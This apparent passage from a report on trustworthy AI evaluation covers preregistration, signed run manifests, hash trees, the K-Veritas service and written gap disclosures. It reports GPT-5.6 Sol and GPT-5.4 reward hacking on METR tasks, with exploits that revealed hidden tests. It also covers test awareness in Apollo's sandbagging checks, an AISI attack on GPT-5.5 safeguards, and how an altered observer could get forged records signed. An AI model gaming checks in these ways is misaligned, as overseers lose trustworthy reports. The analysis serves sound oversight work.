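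Testers will also find things that nobody planned to look for. They should publish these findings, label them "exploratory", and state how many other things they tried. If a tester compares refusals in 20 languages, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one language stands out, the tester can register a follow-up with new requests in that language. Working instructions for a weapon are a real danger even if they came from an unplanned test, but an unplanned test that finds nothing provides little reassurance.

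### What registration did in medicine

Medicine has much more experience with registration. The FDA, the US drug regulator, requires drug companies to register every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, and to fix their methods beforehand. The companies later submit results and raw data, which FDA statisticians re-analyse. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with what medical journals published for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

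| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as positive against it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of 74 (51%) positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the full set. In the 11 trials that the FDA judged unfavourable but the journals presented as positive, the drug had failed on the main outcome fixed in advance. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two placed it below a more favourable one. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them.

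The FDA's list allowed outsiders to discover all this, though only after much effort and without preventing any of it. For the eight older drugs, the researchers worked from paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. When readers cannot easily consult a deposit, it helps the regulator far more than it helps them.

*Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that 32 had no article of their own, but only nine of these were entirely unpublished. The other 23 appeared in articles that combined several trials and seldom gave each trial's result on the original question. A developer could similarly publish only the average of 84 for its twelve evaluations, without the individual scores, so a plan should commit the developer to publishing a result for every entry.

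Reporting has since improved. Medicine introduced registration requirements in 2005, and a 2007 US law made companies post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update under the same title, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of unfavourable trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the inflation of the average benefit had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Five unfavourable trials of one drug, vilazodone, were never published in a journal, and none had a public registry number. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found a sharper change in trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the 2007 law, 10 of 29 unfavourable trials stayed unpublished, while after it all were published, though there were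 only six.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so without registration, researchers might have reported nearly half of them as successes.

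That last figure is the best reason to think registration mattered, because it shows what researchers could have reported instead. The drop from 57% to 8% is weaker evidence. Registration began at the same time as the new period, so its effect cannot be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care was improving, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design cannot show cause.

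Many researchers also ignore or misuse registries. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared late-stage trials in leading journals with their registry entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74%. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that the universities had 1,468 overdue trials without results on the registry in October 2020, although only four of these were legally required to report results in the US. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work reporting that some researchers left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosure. All 41 of the drug-approval trials after 2007 were registered and reported results, but those companies had a legal duty and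 wanted permission to sell a drug, and a developer that registers voluntarily faces neither pressure.

### Where AI evaluation differs from a drug trial

A drug company would struggle to run a trial in secret and register it afterwards, because a trial needs clinics and patients and often takes years. A developer can send 500 requests to a model in an afternoon, see the score, and register a plan the next morning. The registration's timestamp would show only that the plan came before publication. *Frontier Lag* reports that its registration predates its preprint, but that alone would not prove that the plan came before the data.

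The developer can give better proof by registering before it finishes training the model, or by letting an outsider draw the 500 requests from a larger pool after the registration date. Software that counts every run, such as the observer program built by Keita and Homan, would also help, at least for the runs it monitors.

A drug trial with too few patients will also probably miss a real benefit, which hurts the company, whereas a half-hearted test for dangerous capabilities will probably miss a real danger, which suits the developer. Medical registries therefore had less need to enforce a minimum effort than an AI registry would. A developer can also train its model to pass a published test, while publishing a drug trial's protocol doesn't change how patients' bodies respond.

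### Fixed plans for changing models

*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require pre-registration and argues that they should. Some projects do it anyway. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote a dated plan before every paid experiment, including what they would conclude if the result was null or unfavourable. They kept a ledger that links each registered rule to its verdict, and they report two verdicts they would have preferred to avoid.

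Developers can commit to a test plan even if their models change quickly. A plan that names a particular snapshot may be out of date within months, but it can instead give a selection rule, such as "the snapshot that we release", and the developer can apply the same tests to whichever snapshot that turns out to be. A test that was hard when the plan was written may still be too easy by then. Registering early also has an advantage, because nobody can tune a plan to the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) takes its title from this idea.

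*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, shows how to combine a fixed plan with continuing development. The researchers treated all the cases they had already examined as diagnostic. Before the formal test, they fixed the data, scoring and stopping rules, capped the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt. After seeing the formal test data, they could not tune a later version on it and present the result as independent confirmation.

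A model developer could likewise reserve one test for the final snapshot and run it once. This would address the problem of testing snapshots until one passes. If the snapshot failed, the developer would publish the failure, fix the model and use a new reserve test. Frequent failures would use up many tests, and good tests take time to build. When a planned test becomes too easy or irrelevant, the developer can retire it with a dated reason, but the test's number should stay on the list so that readers can see what the developer dropped.

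The objection is stronger for studies with human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* concedes that AI systems evolve too fast for traditional experiments to keep up. This is much less of a problem for an automated test that takes a day.

### Registering signs of danger in advance

A single threshold works for a refusal rate, but developers usually judge the risk of chemical and biological misuse from many tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, propose that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than they expect from the model. None of the three model reports they surveyed, all from spring 2025, set out such conditions concretely, although OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally and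 Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks. Reed and colleagues also wanted developers to state how they would combine the results into a judgement.

Suppose a developer with five biology tests registers that it will raise its risk rating if the model beats human experts on any three. The model beats them on four, but the developer still concludes that the risk is low. It may have a good reason, such as that two of the tests reward memorised facts. But readers can see that it changed its standard after the result, and can ask whether it would have found the same fault if the model had done badly.

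Reed and colleagues do not want the registered set to be binding. They accept that the science is unsettled, and that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole and should revise their interpretations as they learn more. This makes the proposal easier for developers to accept but also easier to evade, since they can nearly always point to something they have learned. A developer could also register a very lenient rule, such as one that requires the model to beat experts on all five tests. If the rule is public, though, outside biologists can object to it before anyone knows how the model scored.

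## Recording, hashing and signing a run

A registered plan helps only if readers can later compare it with what the developer ran. The developer therefore needs a manifest, a file that lists every component of the run with its hash and settings. The developer can copy most entries from the plan, but can add some only after the run, such as the entry for the 500 replies.

### What the manifest lists

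| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Digest of the weight files, with the numerical precision and the version of the software that runs the model |
| Test set | Digest of the file of 500 requests, version 1.0.0 |
| Harness | The exact version of the code, and a digest of the software environment |
| System prompt | The full text of the fifth draft of the standing instructions |
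| Sampling settings | Temperature (the degree of randomness) 0.7, the random seed, reasoning effort "medium" |
| Token budget | At most 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply |
| Attempts | One per request, with no retry except after a crash |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters switched on, with their versions |
| Scorer | The grading instructions and the exact version of the model that grades |
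| Outputs | One digest that covers all 500 transcripts and their scores |
| Run | Start and end times, purpose ("final run"), digest of the registered plan |

Published guidance recommends most of these entries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), from a group of nine countries and the European Union, says to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version, prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules. It also recommends tagging each log with its purpose, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for the final one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the prompt and version of any model that grades the replies, and the evaluator's ties to the developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds the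 budget, including turns, tokens, retries, time and cost.

The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance from one of NIST's centres on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as an initial public draft for voluntary use, with comments open until 31 March. The Network still linked to that draft in July, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The Network's document leaves refusal tests out of its scope, so the developer in the example would be using advice meant for capability tests, though the record-keeping is much the same.

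### Settings that changed a published score

The harness can matter more than anything else in the manifest. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's scores on the same games under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

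| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. Readers could not guess the score even roughly from a manifest that listed the effort but not the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the more generous harness, but ARC Prize ran both and publishes both, because the Standard harness compares models under one shared interface, while the Provider Adapter measures a model with the tools its developer built for it.

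Readers lost this distinction as soon as the scores spread. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the comparison itself. If both scores had come with manifests, anyone could have seen that the harness digests differed.

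The token budget also limits what a test can find. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tested. A score from the smaller budget would have been accurate for that budget but would have understated what the model can do. In a refusal test, if the developer cuts replies off after 50 tokens, a reply that opens with a warning and then gives harmful instructions may look like a refusal.

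Two scores under the same benchmark name may also come from different questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, is part of an update that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. If Epoch had only dropped seven problems, a model that had solved 40 of the original 50 and failed those seven would have risen from 80% to 93% without any change to the model. Readers can use the test set's digest to identify which version a score belongs to.

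A change in scoring can halve a result. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers can follow such an adjustment only if the record includes the scoring rules and the outputs they were applied to.

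For refusals, the safeguards and the attack matter most. AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. They then built a harness that repeated it automatically from one turn to the next. The developer's 82% comes from plain requests, sent once, with filters on, so it doesn't predict what would happen under an attack like AISI's. The manifest should make that obvious.

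A digest of the weights does not record how the model was run. The International Network warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one stores the weights at lower precision or allows less text in the conversation. A misconfigured prompt template can also make a model perform worse without producing an error. Even at temperature zero, when the model should always choose its most likely next word, replies can vary because the provider processes requests in batches.

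### From a folder of files to a signed record

Once the run ends, the developer turns its files into a record in seven steps:

1. It freezes each file, including the transcripts and the scorer's verdicts.
2. It hashes each file.
3. It writes the digests and settings into the manifest, in one standard byte form.
4. It hashes the manifest.
5. It signs that digest with its private key.
6. It gets a trusted timestamp for the signature.
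7. It submits the signed manifest to a transparency log and keeps the receipt.

The standard byte form in step 3 prevents false alarms. `{"refused":410,"total":500}` and `{"total":500,"refused":410}` mean the same thing to a program, but their bytes differ, so their digests do too. A harmless program that reorders the fields when it saves the file would therefore invalidate the signature. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an internet specification from 2020, avoids this by fixing the field order, spacing and number format. Alternatively, the developer can store the exact bytes it signed and never let software rewrite them.

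The manifest contains the other digests, so one signature covers them all. If someone edits one reply, the outputs digest no longer matches the manifest, and if they edit the manifest to fit, the signature check fails. Hashing takes little time. At 500 megabytes a second, a computer hashes a terabyte of weights in about 33 minutes, and the developer has to do this only once per snapshot.

### Checking one transcript out of 500

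The developer may not want to publish all 500 transcripts, since the 90 that are not refusals may contain dangerous instructions. With a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, the developer can reveal one transcript and prove that it belongs to the signed record without revealing the others.

For each transcript, the developer joins the text, its score and a random value of its own, and hashes the result. As with sealed plans, the random value prevents guessing, which would be easy here because refusals are often short and alike. The developer adds 12 empty entries to make 512, which is 2⁹, then hashes the digests in pairs:

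parent = SHA-256(left digest ‖ right digest).

This gives 256 digests, then 128, and so on. After nine rounds one digest is left, called the root, and the developer puts it in the manifest as the outputs entry. (Real designs also mark transcripts and pairs differently before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a transcript.)

To open transcript 137, the developer supplies its text, score and random value, along with nine digests. One is the digest of the neighbouring transcript, and the others are the neighbouring digests at each higher level. The reader hashes the transcript, combines the result with the nine digests in order, and compares the final value with the signed root. If the developer had changed a word of the transcript, the values would not match. The nine digests take up 288 bytes and reveal nothing useful about the other 499 transcripts.

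The tree is convenient but not necessary for a test of this size. The developer could publish all 500 digests in a 16,000-byte list, and readers could check any transcript against it. The saving from a tree becomes important with long records of agents at work, where checking one entry in a million takes only 20 further digests.

The reader should choose which transcripts to open, and only after the developer has signed the root. If the developer chose, it could pick only good ones. Suppose the developer counts 410 of 500 responses as refusals, but 60 of those 410 contain harmful instructions. A reader who opens 20 of the 410 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 60. The developer should publish all 500 scores with their digests, so that readers can add up the total themselves and use the sample to check the grading.

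Dangerous transcripts can go to a smaller group. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. With a hash tree, a government institute could read all 500 transcripts while the public read 20 harmless ones, and both could check what they read against the same signed root.

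### Where in-toto and Sigstore fit

Developers can use the existing file format from in-toto, an open framework that software publishers use for signed statements about how they built a program. A statement has a subject, which is a file identified by its digest, and a claim about that subject in a declared format. In the example, the subject would be the snapshot, and the claim would include the manifest's digest and the result, 410 of 500.

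Sigstore is a free service for signing such statements without keeping a long-lived private key. The signer logs in with an existing account, and the service issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a temporary key. The signer uses the key once and discards it, and a public log records the signature. Readers can check that, for example, the developer's evaluation team signed the record on 30 June. They still depend on the security of the team's account, because anyone who takes it over can sign as the team.

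Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, combine the two for language models. Before a company uses a model, a software gate would verify signed claims about the model's training and release, including a summary of its evaluations. The gate would then admit the model, block it or hold it for a person to examine. Because each claim includes the digest of the weights, nobody can attach a good safety result to a different model with the same file name. The result also does not carry over to a fine-tuned or compressed copy, which has a different digest. This is usually appropriate, because such changes can weaken refusals. The paper presents a design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet.

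Keita and Homan object that neither in-toto nor Sigstore ties a number to the computation that produced it. The tools show only who made a claim and which files it concerns.

### When the evaluator has only an API

Outside evaluators usually send requests to a model over the internet through an API, so they never receive its weights and cannot hash them. They can still hash the test set, their harness, every request as sent, every reply as received, and the scorer. They can also record the model's name and version label, the provider, the time of each request, and any build number the provider returns.

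This leaves the evaluator relying on the provider's word for which model it tested. If the developer changed the weights halfway through the 500 requests, the evaluator's digests would still verify. The evaluator could send the same few requests at the start and end of the run and look for changes, or compare a small sample with published scores, as the International Network recommends for detecting a badly served model. Either check could catch a large change but would probably miss a subtle one. It would be better for the developer to sign a statement of which snapshot answered requests during those hours. If the statement turned out to be false, the developer could not deny having made it.

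### Who holds the signing key

The value of a signature depends on what its holder was in a position to know.

| Key holder | What a valid signature shows | What the holder could still get wrong or invent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer claims 410 of 500 for this snapshot and cannot later deny it | The whole run |
| Outside evaluator | Someone outside the company reports the result and, if it ran the harness itself, saw the 500 replies | Which weights answered, if it had only an API |
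| Independent service | The record existed when the service signed it, and nobody has changed it since | Everything in the record, if the service saw only a digest |

An evaluator's signature means that someone other than the developer vouches for the claim. The evaluator may depend on the developer for payment or future access, so the record should include its ties to the developer. Although it may know less about the run than either of them, the independent service has the least reason to lie.

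A record can carry several signatures, each covering what its signer knows. The developer would sign the identity of the snapshot, the evaluator would sign the test, harness, replies and score, and the timestamping service would sign the date. To fake the whole record, the developer and evaluator would have to collude, or one would have to deceive the other.

A thief who steals the developer's private key in May can sign a false scorecard and date it March. The developer should announce the theft and replace the key, and readers should then accept only signatures that an independent timestamp or log places before the theft. The genuine March scorecard passes this test, but the false one fails because its first timestamp is from May or later. Without independent timestamps, every signature made with the key would become doubtful. A developer that regretted an honest result could also claim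 a theft to disown it, but a timestamp from long before the supposed theft would make that claim hard to believe.

If the developer discovers the 60 wrongly graded replies, it should publish a second manifest with the corrected score of 350 out of 500 (70%), the digest of the first manifest and the reason for the change. Both manifests remain in the log. The scorer's digest will differ between them. The developer should hash the replies separately from their scores so that readers can check that the replies' digest is the same in both manifests and only the grading changed.

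### K-Veritas, a service that signs observed runs

Keita and Homan run a public service called K-Veritas. It pairs an observer program on the researcher's computer with a remote service that holds the signing key.

The researcher adds `kveritas run` in front of the usual command. The observer captures everything the experiment prints and picks out the reported scores. It hashes the source files before and after the run, and regularly samples processor, memory, graphics card and disk use. At the end, it combines all this into a single SHA-256 digest and sends only those 64 characters to the service, so the data never leaves the researcher's computer. The service returns a signature, and the researcher gets a signed report that anyone can verify.

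The observer also notifies the service at the end of each run, and the signed report states how many runs there were and how many the researcher kept. If the developer in the example tried all five system prompts under the observer, readers would see that there were five runs and ask about the other four.

One public record, from October 2026, covers a researcher who used K-Veritas while training a small language model with 15 million parameters from llama2.c, a public code project by Andrej Karpathy. The run took 2 hours and 23 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and the model ended with a validation loss (a measure of prediction error) of 1.1907. The record lists one run, which the researcher kept, and 66 source files that did not change during it. The graphics card reached 99% of its capacity, as one would expect from real training. The record contains 7,200 hardware samples. One sample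 a second would give about 8,580, so perhaps the software stops counting after two hours.

The hardware samples are meant to expose a script that prints good scores without running the test. They help much less with the developer's refusal test. If the harness sends requests to an API, the model runs on the provider's machines, and the observed computer does almost nothing whether the test is real or fake. Another record that Keita and Homan present has this weakness. It covers a 1.8-second evaluation that yielded eight samples, which the report states are too few to judge.

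### Could an altered observer lie?

Keita and Homan put their security claim in mathematical form. Let R be the record of the run that the observer witnessed, and R\* some other record with a signature σ\*. For every attacker of the kinds they cover,

Pr[σ\* verifies for R\*, and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash,

where ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash the chance of finding two records with the same digest. Both are practically zero. In other words, a false record can pass only if someone breaks the cryptography.

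The claim holds if the service signs only digests that come from an honest observer. But the observer runs on the researcher's computer, and the service cannot check what went into a 64-character digest. A developer could alter the observer, or write a program that imitates it, and fill in 410 refusals, a plausible two hours of hardware samples and a count of one run. The developer could then send the digest of this false record and get a genuine signature without breaking any cryptography.

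The published design does not clearly prevent this. Keita and Homan's list of attacks covers tampering with the operating system and the hardware's built-in software, but not an altered observer. The omission matters because they argue that K-Veritas forces a cheat to run real computation or compromise the core of the operating system, when changing one ordinary program might be enough. The service may have defences that the paper does not describe, such as accepting digests only from programs that contain a secret, but a determined developer could extract a secret from a program on its own machine.

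Researchers can get false records signed without having the signing key if the service signs any digest it receives. If a developer is willing to alter the observer, the signature proves about as much as a trusted timestamp, which also comes from a service that receives only a digest.

Even with an honest observer, the developer can try four system prompts without K-Veritas, then run a fifth with it. The record will correctly show one observed run, but readers may wrongly assume it was the only run. The count would be more convincing if a third party controlled access to the snapshot and counted every request to it.

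K-Veritas is still useful against weaker forms of cheating. A researcher who edits a table after the run, or drops a failed run that the observer saw, will leave a mismatch. Most people who inflate their results a little are unlikely to rewrite the observer to do it. K-Veritas protects much less against a frontier developer with skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake. An outside evaluator could run the observer on its own machine, or special hardware could attest to which program produced the digest. Keita and Homan name hardware support as their next step. Anyone with a similar graphics card can also check the llama2.c record by repeating the training in an afternoon, because the code and data are public, but outsiders can't do this with an unreleased snapshot.

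K-Veritas can also record AI agents, whose actions have to stay in order. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁),

where eⱼ is the record of action j. The service signs the start of the chain and the final value. If someone later deletes action 12, every hash after it changes and the check fails at that point. The software records each chosen type of action, such as running a command or writing a file, before the action takes effect, so an agent cannot act first and skip the entry. This is a good fit for dangerous-capability tests, in which an agent may take thousands of steps, though a developer that controls the recording software could alter that too.

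### How far signing has spread

Signed evaluation results remain rare. K-Veritas is the clearest case of a tool in use, and its public registry holds 43 records by its creators' count. Judging by the records' numbers, all date from October 2026. They cover fields from robotics to databases, and the published examples are small academic experiments. Keita and Homan were still inviting conferences to accept the reports as an optional extra, and they expect conferences to take three to eight years to require them.

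The signed reports planned for *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* would include hashes of the manifest, the agent's version and the model's identifiers. The paper also proposes a sealed manifest that stores the expected answers as commitments, so that the software could check an agent's answers without revealing the expected ones to the team building the agent. Tan and colleagues' gate is at a similar stage.

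Guidance for evaluators from the International Network, the Canadian government and OpenAI describes in detail what to record, but none of it asks evaluators to sign the result. The closest is the Network's request for the code's commit hash, a fingerprint that version-control software generates automatically.

No well-known example exists of a frontier developer signing the safety results in its system cards, but nobody seems to have searched the cards systematically for signatures, so there may be an exception. The unsigned evaluation services that Ansari examined are products for customers, not developers' reports on their own models. Tools to sign a PDF or a results file have existed for decades, and a developer could start with its next system card at almost no cost. It would gain little at present, because hardly any readers check signatures and no guideline or customer is known to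 demand them.

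## Writing down the known gaps

Readers can learn what an evaluation missed only if the developer writes it down, ideally in a list that the developer signs with the rest of the record. Many published reports have a paragraph on limitations, but it often gives readers little help in deciding how far to trust a particular number.

### Seven kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | In the example | Likely effect |
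|---|---|---|
| Test not run | No requests in languages other than English | The refusal rate may be lower in those languages |
| Result withheld | The score of a biology test on the registered list | Readers may suspect a bad score |
| Tested snapshot differs from the released one | Two more weeks of training after the test | Could go either way |
| Weak elicitation (too little effort to draw out what the model can do) | One attempt per request | 82% is too high for a user who keeps trying |
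| Faulty items or scorer | The grader counts any reply that contains "I can't help with that" | 82% is too high |
| Signs that the model knew it was being tested | Some replies mention a safety test | 82% is probably too high |
| Risk without a test | Harm that builds up over months of conversation | Nobody has measured it |

Faulty items can make a result too low or too high. For instance, a model cannot solve a task with a missing file, but a leaked answer makes a task trivial.

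The safeguards that outsiders tested on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, differed from those users received. AISI's experts took six hours to develop an attack on the safeguards. OpenAI then updated them several times, though the model's weights may have stayed the same. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that a configuration fault in the version it supplied kept AISI from verifying the final setup.

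METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public chart of how long a task each model can complete, is a good example of how to report tests that an evaluator has not run. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, says its capacity is limited, and names three recent models without an estimate (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5).

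A risk without a test is harder to describe, because evaluators have no failed or missing run to point to. METR (2026) gives an example in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If future models misbehave much less often under observation, they may have improved or learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing cannot determine which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

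### What an entry should contain

Each entry should state what is missing, why, which way it could bias the result, which claim it weakens, who has seen anything withheld, and when the developer will close the gap. The developer in the example might write these three entries:

| Field | Entry 1: repeated requests | Entry 2: doubtful grading | Entry 3: biology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Any test of a user who rephrases a request after a refusal | A full human check of the 410 replies graded as refusals | The score and transcripts of a registered test |
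| Why | No time before launch | One person had time to read 50, chosen at random; 7 gave harmful instructions | The transcripts describe dangerous procedures |
| Likely bias | Makes the model look safer than it is for persistent users | Makes 82% too high, perhaps by 11 points | Readers cannot tell |
| Claim weakened | "The model refuses 82% of harmful requests" | The same claim, and the pass against the 80% threshold | "The model gives little help with biological weapons" |
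| Who has seen the withheld part | Nothing withheld | A government institute has all 410 replies | The same institute, whose signed statement is attached |
| Closing date | 30 September: ten attempts at each of 100 requests | 31 July: two people read all 410 | Score by 31 October; transcripts never |

The second entry lets readers correct the score. The grader was wrong about 7 of the 50 sampled refusals, or 14%. At that rate, about 57 of the 410 reported refusals were wrongly graded, which leaves 353 real refusals out of 500, or 71%. Because a sample of 50 is small, the share of wrongly graded refusals could plausibly be from 7% to 26%. That puts the refusal rate between about 61% and 76%, assuming the grader was right about the other 90 replies. This whole range is below the registered threshold of 80%, which the reported score passed.

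The sentence "Evaluations have limitations, and results may not reflect real-world use" is less useful than these entries. It is true, but it would be just as true in a rival's scorecard, and readers can't tell from it whether the refusal rate is more likely to be 80% or 40%, or whether anyone is working on the problem.

The reason given for each gap should be frank. "No time before launch" is more useful than "out of scope", because it shows that the developer could have closed the gap by waiting. The closing date can be "never" for unpublished transcripts that explain how to make a weapon, as long as someone outside the company has read them. The developer can list only the gaps it has noticed and is willing to admit, so outside evaluators should be able to add entries.

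### How scoring changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on one doubtful part of a test. METR gives a model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually runs each task six times. For most of the tasks it has also paid skilled people to do the work and recorded how long they took. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. A simple form of such a curve is

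p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard harness. In some intermediate submissions, it included exploits that revealed the hidden tests for a task. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these runs.

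| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement and warns on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

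The standard method makes the result comparable with those for earlier models, but it may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting the shortcuts as successes may overstate the model's ability, since finding a leaked answer is a different skill from doing the work. METR could narrow the range by repairing the tasks and running them again. It notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

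METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Because METR explained this, readers can see that the conclusion does not depend on the 11.3-hour figure and that part of the evidence came from the company whose model was being evaluated.

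The gap in the GPT-5.4 estimate was less troublesome. Human review cut the estimate from roughly 13 hours to 6, and METR stood behind a corrected figure and added the model to its chart in April. METR's policy is to publish only estimates it stands behind, and in early September the chart still had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. The policy is sensible, but anyone who looks only at the chart will miss the model that cheated most. OpenAI recommends that evaluators show which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

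### When the model recognises the test

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Apollo Research looked for it in GPT-5.5 by giving the model reason to think that a high score might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, scoring 99.6% on one test where it had an incentive to score below 50%.

Apollo also read the model's written reasoning. In 52% of the samples with the incentive, the model showed moderate or stronger signs of believing that it was in an alignment evaluation, and in some it called the exercise a sandbagging or deception test. Without the incentive, the share with such signs was 0%. The incentive seems to have made the model suspect a test, which weakens the good result, as with Meta's Muse Spark.

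The two percentages allow a partial check. If both cover the same samples, the model answered wrongly in 0.4% of them and gave no clear sign of suspicion in 48%. Even if every wrong answer fell within that 48%, the model would still have been right in about 99.2% of those samples, so voiced suspicion can't explain the good result. Unvoiced suspicion might still explain it, and Apollo could not count that by reading the model's reasoning.

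A gap entry should give the share of samples with signs of awareness, and report the model's behaviour separately for samples with and without them. Apollo's results for other models suggest that evaluators will often need such entries. Across its tests, the share of samples with voiced awareness rose from 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex to 17.3% for one of GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model was completely wrong about the purpose of one of Apollo's sandbagging tests in about 70% of samples. A model that misreads a test may change its behaviour in unexpected ways, so evaluators can't assume that awareness always makes results look better.

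Apollo's GPT-5.5 results also have a gap, because Apollo tested what OpenAI calls a "representative checkpoint" rather than the final model. OpenAI disclosed this, but readers have to take its word that the checkpoint was close enough to the final model.

### Results before and after safeguards

Because the developer tested its model with safeguards in place, the 82% doesn't measure how much dangerous knowledge the model has. Suppose one model, with its safeguards removed, would give working instructions for 80% of the harmful requests, and another for 5%. With safeguards on, both refuse 410 of the 500 requests. If the 90 requests that get through are typical of the rest, the first model gives about 72 sets of working instructions and the second gives four or five. The difference would be larger if someone found a way around the safeguards.

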